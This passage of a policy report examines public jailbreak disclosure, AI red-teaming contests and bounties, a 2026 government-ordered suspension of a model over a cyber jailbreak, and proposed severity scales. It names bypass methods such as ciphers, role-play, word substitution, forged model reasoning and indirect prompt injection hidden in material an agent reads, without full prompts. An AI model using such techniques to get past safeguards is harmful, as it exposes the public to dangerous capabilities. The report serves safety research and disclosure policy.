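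It is also unclear how much additional harm the jailbreaks have caused. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as yet to happen. It reports that developers and government AI institutes now consider such an attack a credible concern, whether cyber, biological or chemical.

### Did publication help defenders or attackers more?

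The strongest evidence that publication helped defenders comes from the first months of public jailbreaking. Inie and colleagues found that many of the techniques they had been shown stopped working on the most popular models, partly because jailbreakers shared them so openly. Their participants saw methods fail from one week to the next. Developers used the pages that collected jailbreaks as a reference, and they urgently needed people with these skills. At that time the companies had little else to learn from, and the public's use of the prompts was mostly harmless.

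Other results from the same year are less encouraging. The earliest of the five most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had been online for more than 240 days. Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models. The best ones succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% or more on two open-weight models, ChatGLM and Vicuna. The developers of those two models could not fix copies already downloaded. Posting a jailbreak for one model may therefore expose several others. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of most of the models, but only LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper.

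Barton-Cooper and Gleave want far more outside testing but oppose posting powerful jailbreaks openly, because someone could use one to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. They argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, reporting a jailbreak privately would bring most of the benefit of posting it publicly, with much less danger. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and has contacts that most hobbyists lack, yet he and Barton-Cooper say companies dispute how serious a finding is and do not promise to act on it. A public post is harder to ignore, which was also Schneier's main argument for full disclosure in 2001.

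How much a public jailbreak helps an attacker depends largely on what the attacker could do without it. In 2023 there was often an easy substitute. Dolly, an open-weight model from Databricks, answered 86% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so a new DAN prompt gave criminals little they could not already get. A jailbreak is more useful to an attacker when it unlocks a hosted model that can do things freely available models cannot. The case for posting working universal jailbreaks was fairly good when Walker posted his, but it became weaker as models improved.

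The case for telling the public that a safeguard has failed is as strong as it was in earlier hacker communities, and a finder can usually do so without releasing the prompt. But the developer can then dismiss the claim, and outsiders cannot check it. Withholding new prompts would also leave the old ones public. One study found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all made by combining simple techniques that were already public.

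## Contests and bounties for AI jailbreaks

People who posted jailbreaks on Reddit and X seldom mentioned how many attempts had failed. Organisers of contests and bounties can count failures too, so their results give the best available evidence of how hard a model is to break. But those results depend heavily on who took part, what they could win and what counted as success.

### The first large contests

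In August 2023 about 2,200 people attacked chatbots at DEF CON, the Las Vegas hacker conference where Dmitry Sklyarov had spoken in 2001. Eight companies supplied models, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 tasks, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number or get a sum wrong. Participants held more than 17,000 conversations, and the top scorers won graphics cards. Many tasks were easy, especially those that only required a model to make a mistake. The organisers waited until the following year to publish detailed results.

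HackAPrompt, an online contest that began in May 2023, had ten levels with increasingly strict defences. At each level, participants tried to make a model print a fixed, harmless phrase. About 2,800 people competed for prizes worth some $35,000 and sent more than 600,000 prompts to three models. The organisers published the prompts for other researchers to use.

These events showed that large numbers of people, many of them beginners, could break the models of 2023. They are weaker evidence of how likely a determined attacker is to get dangerous help from a well-defended model, because DEF CON's participants had less than an hour and HackAPrompt's winners only got models to produce a silly phrase.

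### Anthropic's invited bounty

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a protection system it had not yet released. The system used safety classifiers to check requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 800 people applied through HackerOne and that Anthropic invited 405 of them, including professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. Only 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

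Anthropic gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten. To judge the detail, researchers put each question to a version of the model without safeguards and listed the facts that its answers usually contained. Another model then checked how many of those facts appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed and try once more.

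None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and only nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the most successful person passed on six by combining several reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about the hours people had worked. From these surveys and the usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic publicised the low end of that range, as "more than 3,000 hours".

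The classifiers achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which no commercial product could do. The grading also had weaknesses. Many of the best reports worked by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent, or by getting an answer so long that it included some of the expected facts, so those reports may have been scored as more dangerous than they were. On the other hand, people were paid for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

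Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic reasoned that an amateur trying to make such a weapon would need help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, but a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. An attacker who needs help with only one step would still have a 60% chance of getting it.

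### The public demonstration

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version for a week. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the research paper, gives the rules and results. The contest had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader indicated whether participants could move on. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

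No entrant passed every level in the first five days, but four, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Their methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones. The larger prize required the same approach to work on every level. Anthropic judged one jailbreak universal. It judged another borderline because the finder had to make substantial changes for some questions and supply parts of the last answer. The other two did not qualify. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total, more than it had promised.

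| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed the first level |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback from the grader | One retry for most of the programme | Repeated attempts |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |
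| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Anthropic's post describes the 339 as everyone who tried, but the company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counts only people who got past the first question, so the number who tried was probably higher.

The demonstration took less estimated total effort than the invited bounty, so more effort does not explain the different results. One likely reason is that Anthropic had made the classifiers less strict. In its tests, the updated system increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The grader's feedback also helped. According to the safeguards report, participants needed at least 40 rounds of it to pass the sixth question, while most people in the invited bounty had a single retry. The prize may have mattered too, although the first finishers might have needed until the sixth day anyway. Each of the four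 spent at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Because Anthropic changed all these things at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have no grader to confirm that a chemical recipe was correct. It also pointed out that it could normally repair its classifiers during an attack, whereas it left them unchanged for the week of the contest. But a real attacker could spend months on the task, or use a jailbreak that somebody else had found.

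The successful jailbreaks also weakened the model's answers. On the sixth question, the answers that passed contained an average of 6.0 of the expected facts, compared with 9.6 from an unguarded model. Passing answers were slightly better than the unguarded model's on one of the eight questions and worse on the other seven. Part of the gap is probably because people moved on as soon as they passed.

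### Anthropic's later bounties

In 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company reported that this bounty and other tests had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and said it had ways to fix them. It then made the bounty permanent, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Participants must apply, and those accepted get free access to the protected model.

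*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares results from four systems that bounty hunters attacked. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
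| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The 2024 result depended on blocking a large share of ordinary traffic, but the newest system refused only 0.05% of it. The small number of serious jailbreaks still makes the improvement uncertain. Even if the newest system were as easy to break as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one serious jailbreak about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between tests, and gave later participants practice questions.

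No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, using considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty correctly showed that the system was hard to break, but its participants' failure to find a universal jailbreak did not mean that none existed.

Before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to HEAL Security. After Pliny claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, Anthropic said some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information available elsewhere, SecurityWeek's Kovacs reported. 0DIN, a separate bounty programme for AI flaws, claimed in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that it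 already held eleven bypasses of the model. Pliny's and 0DIN's claims do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's, because a bypass that works on only a few requests or gets only mild answers would not have counted in Anthropic's bounty.

### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the largest series of open contests. In its first contest, in September and October 2024, 631 people made about 100,000 attempts to break 25 models and shared $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan then set up a permanent platform called the Arena, which anyone can join.

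The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, helped run a contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on attacking AI agents, which are models that can take actions with software tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings. They might try to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records, or get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a customer identified as 14. An automated judge gave quick decisions, and government experts reviewed appeals. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of breaks, speed, and being the first to break a model.

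Participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4%. Every model failed repeatedly. The success rate per user session was 12.7% overall, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hid instructions in material the agent was reading. Much of the contest therefore measured a danger to an agent's user rather than jailbreaking in the usual sense.

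Many attacks also worked on models and tasks they had not been written for. The researchers tried 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts. One short template, with only the request changed, worked on 58% of the tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

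A later contest offered $40,000 for indirect prompt injections that stayed hidden from the user in the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates probably overstate the risk from one message in ordinary use, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger.

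Attacks on strong models transferred much better than attacks on weak ones. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Publishing an attack on the best-defended model could therefore expose most of its competitors. The organisers released only 95 successful attacks on Qwen, none of which worked on a closed model. They gave developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and gave everything to the British and American government institutes.

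By December 2026 the Arena had held 19 contests covering 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, and had paid more than $1 million in prizes, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The latest contest ran from 16 to 27 November. Attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Totals that appear to be for this contest show 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 successes. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) broke at least one model.

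Amazon ran a different kind of contest, a tournament in which five university teams built automated attackers and five built safe coding assistants for them to attack (Sahai, Goyal et al., 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). This format tests defences against attackers that can run continuously, but they can only be as inventive as their builders make them.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has paid for universal jailbreaks through a series of smaller, private programmes. The first, announced in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), set ten questions about biological and chemical risks. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answered with one prompt in a new conversation, and $10,000 to the first team to get them all answered with several prompts.

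OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the design and also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the questions to five and restricted testing to the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

| Announced | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
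|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI looks for people with experience in AI red teaming, security or biological risk. It has invited some specialists directly and considers applications from others. Everyone it accepts must sign an NDA.

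Neither the GPT-5 announcement nor the one in July 2026 gives results from earlier rounds, including how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. The larger reward could mean that nobody had succeeded, or that too few skilled people had applied. These programmes give outsiders much weaker evidence than Anthropic's, which came with figures they could debate.

OpenAI was more open about gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In 2025 it offered $500,000 in prizes for flaws in the model through Kaggle, a website for data science contests, where entrants published their methods. Durner, one of the prize-winners, praised an entry that got past the model's rules by forging the model's own reasoning (*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*). Participants in both of Gray Swan's agent contests also used forged reasoning successfully, and in the second it had the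 highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Published entries let other developers check their models for the same weakness, which they cannot do with a jailbreak covered by an NDA.

### Reading a success rate

A contest can show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is secure, because other people might break it under different rules. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rightly argues that contests are still a better guide than a fixed set of old attacks, because people adapt to each defence. For the same reason, a contest's results become out of date as attackers learn.

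Organisers can make the same results look very different by choosing what to count. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants succeeded on 3.2% of attempts but on 12.8% of the answers they submitted for judging, because they usually submitted only the promising ones. In another Arena contest, an attack had to succeed in all of several test cases, and Gray Swan reported that about 7% of submissions passed. Such a rule helps identify reliable attacks by excluding lucky ones, but a lucky attack may be enough for someone who needs an agent to make only one bad payment.

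A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous, since attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 39% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, though. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so some scenarios were evidently much harder than others. The number of scenarios broken is often more informative than the average success rate, especially when participants can choose which scenarios to work on.

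Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. One participant wrote all 63 versions of an attack that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not taken part, several models might have looked safer.

### Rewards, participants and refusals

Rewards for jailbreaks are small compared with the highest prices for software flaws. OpenAI's reward is $50,000, while Google offers $250,000 for a complete Chrome exploit and Apple offers at least $2 million for the most valuable attacks on iPhones. A jailbreak generally takes less skill to develop and has fewer known buyers, and the AI company can often block it within days.

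Anthropic's safeguards report calculates that the company's top payment at the time, $26,000, was worth $520 an hour to someone who needed 50 hours, but only successful participants earn that rate. Dividing the total payments by the estimated hours gives about $20 an hour for the invited bounty and $15 for the public demonstration, so someone who wanted a reliable income would have little reason to enter.

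Most participants must therefore have had other motives, as in software bounties. Open contests also attract newcomers. In *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, Croft describes entering Gray Swan's first contest from Puerto Rico, an idea that would have seemed laughable a year earlier. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* puts the Arena's community at more than 23,000 people, far more than any developer could invite to a private test.

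Some of the people best able to break a model stay away from contests and bounties, as Pliny did when Anthropic issued a public challenge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the GPT-5.5 bounty got a mostly critical reception on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Users objected to the NDA and to having no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. One said the subject was "very much within my areas of interest" but that an NDA was a lot to ask. Nobody knows how many capable people feel the same way. If many do, a private bounty that ends without a winner has tested the model against a weaker group than it will face after release.

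## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the severity scales that followed

Anthropic's bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 before the company released it in June 2026. Three days after the release, the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow, and Anthropic switched the model off worldwide. The company and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and they had no shared scale for measuring its severity.

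### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive security programme, could use Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, so only its safeguards kept the public from those abilities.

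Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. It also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, since stricter classifiers miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this band of requests the "safety margin" and made Fable 5's much larger than any earlier model's.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report then reached the government, though Anthropic has not said who passed it on. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that officials had also heard of jailbreaks by several other companies. The administration described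 its source as a "highly credible trusted partner".

According to CNAS, officials acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The department used export-control law, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

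Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the government's letter contained no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic had reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak.

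Anthropic also objected to the government's standard. It argued that nobody could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials treated every company the same way. The US government had not treated OpenAI the same way. In April the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, and the US government had not imposed export controls on that model.

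The officials still had reasons to worry. A jailbreak of Fable 5 might give access to the abilities of Mythos 5, which GPT-5.5 did not have. The UK institute had also developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, as cited by CNAS. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

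Attack methods had improved too. An attacker usually learns only whether a prompt worked on a closed model, which gives little help in improving a failed one. In February 2026 the UK institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which uses the proportion of deliberately distorted requests that get through as a score to improve on. An official who knew of this work had little reason to assume that a jailbreak would remain narrow.

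Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit demonstration. The company listed eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

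These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained only what an attacker could get elsewhere. An order against foreign users made little sense if its purpose was to protect abilities that a Chinese model already had. But the tests are less informative about what the technique might have produced on other code, because weaker models' success on easy flaws does not rule out its use to find a flaw that only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos 5. On 26 June, CNAS still called the severity contested.

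Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, while its later post added the exploit code. Anthropic called the whole episode a "borderline case" involving routine defensive work. That is generous, because the company has said it intends to block the automatic writing of exploits, and the jailbreak got Fable 5 to do something of that kind, even if far weaker models could do it too.

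### The return of Fable 5

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it said, the model might give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique and does not measure how well the classifier would stop a reworded version. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

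The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reported this increase, but Anthropic gave no figure for it. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a first-hand case in which the blocked request to Fable 5 was only for help finding recent research on jailbreaks.

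Opus 4.8 was also one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities and written the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were right, the new classifier did little to keep this help from attackers, while interrupting programmers more often. But it gave the government a specific fix that CAISI could test, which may have been what the two sides needed to end the dispute.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a channel on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The company still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process.

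### Pliny's separate claim

Pliny the Prompter had meanwhile publicly announced a different bypass of Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber, the claimed methods included unusual characters and fictional stories. Anthropic denied that Pliny had broken its core safeguards.

Anthropic defended itself similarly in both cases, saying the answers gave an attacker little or nothing new. But it understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, Amazon's. Pliny's posts were public, but it was Amazon's privately circulated report that led to a worldwide shutdown. The finder's credibility with officials apparently mattered more than publicity. For decades, hobbyists had published flaws and forced companies to respond, but none of them had a large company's access to the government.

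### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. If every model has some jailbreak, the existence of one is not a good enough reason alone to withdraw a model. The proof does not establish how hard a successful prompt is to find or how much harm it can do, so developers and governments need to judge each jailbreak by its severity.

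Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version at the start of July. In the same post, Anthropic described what Fable 5's classifiers should block or allow. They should always block work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply. They should also block high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits, until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users. Low-risk work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, is often allowed, but much of it falls within the safety margin. Ordinary debugging and patching should be allowed.

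A jailbreak that unlocks something within the safety margin is minor in Anthropic's terms. One that unlocks a specific harmful task is narrow but harmful, and one that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks is universal. The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, turns these distinctions into a rating based on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score, 4, is for help that matches or greatly speeds up the work of an expert and could have severe consequences.
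- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work or stays secret with a trusted finder gets 0.

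A grader first scores the jailbreak's capability gain. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-1 (low) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

The grader can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it are an especially dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another. This rule partly corrects a problem with adding the scores together. A jailbreak that finds one disastrous flaw might get a low total because it is narrow and hard to reproduce, but a grader can still treat it as an emergency.

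#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free component that a huge number of programs use to record events. The flaw let a stranger run code on a server by getting the server to record specially written text.

Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would be high, so the grader would continue to the other three axes. If the technique found only this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth. But a new, hard-to-find and critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising the final level, so the jailbreak could still rank near the top of the scale.

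If someone used a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today, the grading would stop at CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain no new capability. In 2021, that answer would have given an attacker access to countless servers.

#### What the scale rewards

The zero rule would also have settled the dispute over Fable 5 in Anthropic's favour. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero, and the jailbreak that led to the model's worldwide shutdown would have been rated informational. Anthropic therefore had an obvious interest in a scale that started with its strongest argument. The rule is still defensible, because an attacker has no reason to jailbreak a well-guarded model for help that an easier one already gives.

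Because the baseline moves, each release of a capable model with weak safeguards also makes jailbreaks of every other model less severe on the scale, even though attackers now have more help. Developers can use the score to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a government that wants to know whether the overall danger is growing also needs to track the baseline. The testing organisation FAR.AI began a comparison in July that could help with tracking it. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Such a ranking shows where attackers can get this help most cheaply.

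Because of the discoverability axis, publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score. This is realistic, but it also lets a finder who feels ignored raise the score by posting the prompt.

### Comparison with CVSS

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. The non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams owns the system, according to the bug bounty company Intigriti. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10 and combine how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much that could damage a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. React's 2025 flaw and Log4Shell both scored 10.0.

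Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10.0 because it describes what the flaw does to an unpatched server, which has not changed. CJS instead measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. CVSS would also be a poor fit for most jailbreaks, for the same reason they fall outside the CVE catalogue.

Security teams have complained for years that CVSS is a bad guide to which flaws to fix first. The base score does not account for whether attackers are using a flaw, whether a vulnerable machine is reachable from the internet, or what the machine is for. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair requirements on CVSS and now uses decision rules that account for a flaw's circumstances.

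Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS can help organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that CVSS-based strategies need. No similar system exists for jailbreaks, and outsiders would find it hard to build one because the developers of hosted models hold most of the evidence about who is using which technique.

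Resilient Cyber argues that any jailbreak scale should include the systems and data a model can reach. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's servers. This criticism is useful to a company deciding how to protect its own agents. It matters less for the danger that led to the Fable 5 order, which was that an attacker could use an ordinary account to get exploit code and then attack somebody else.

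### Other scales and the problem of self-grading

Others had tried to score jailbreaks before Anthropic did. 0DIN, the AI bounty programme, had described a CVSS-like framework in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which included a measure of how many models a technique affects. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, was developing AIVSS, a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. CNAS proposed four axes for scoring jailbreaks four days before Anthropic announced its draft.

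In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed an industry version. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the proposal was a CVSS-style system covering capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum therefore kept at least three of the four ideas in Anthropic's draft. Its involvement also brought in OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its partners in June. Forum members had already agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*.

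| Scale | Proposed by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A non-profit for security response teams | Ease of exploiting a software flaw, and the damage to the system |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity, July 2026 | Anthropic, with industry partners | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability |
| CNAS, June 2026 | A think tank | Universality, depth, danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, how widely it can spread |
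| Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 | An industry body | Capability gain, scope and ease of deployment |

The main idea in CNAS's proposal that Anthropic's axes lack is "depth", which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that lasts through a long conversation or agent task. Depth could matter a great deal for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. Anthropic's breadth axis partly covers it, since a broader technique is more likely to work at every step.

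Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a severity scale owned by the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer a body such as OWASP to run it. Its writer has an interest in this recommendation as a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project, but the objection is sound. The rule against lowering a score applies only after the developer has chosen the four initial scores, and a developer that sets capability gain at zero doesn't have to score the other three.

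CNAS would have two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity, somewhat as CERT/CC checked reports of software flaws. Under this system, officials could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models themselves, perhaps before ordering a shutdown. But the NSA also uses software flaws for spying, so some people who find jailbreaks may not want to report them to it.

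Even with a trusted score, no one would have to fix a jailbreak by a particular date. Anthropic has promised to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers otherwise set their own timetables for updating their safeguards.

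## Reporting channels and legal protection for finders of AI jailbreaks

A severity score is useful only once someone who can fix the jailbreak knows about it. As of December 2026, a person who finds a serious jailbreak can apply to a private bounty, email the developer, go to an outside programme or post it on X. The best option depends on which company made the model and what the jailbreak unlocks, and some finders have hardly any choice.

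### What the large developers accept

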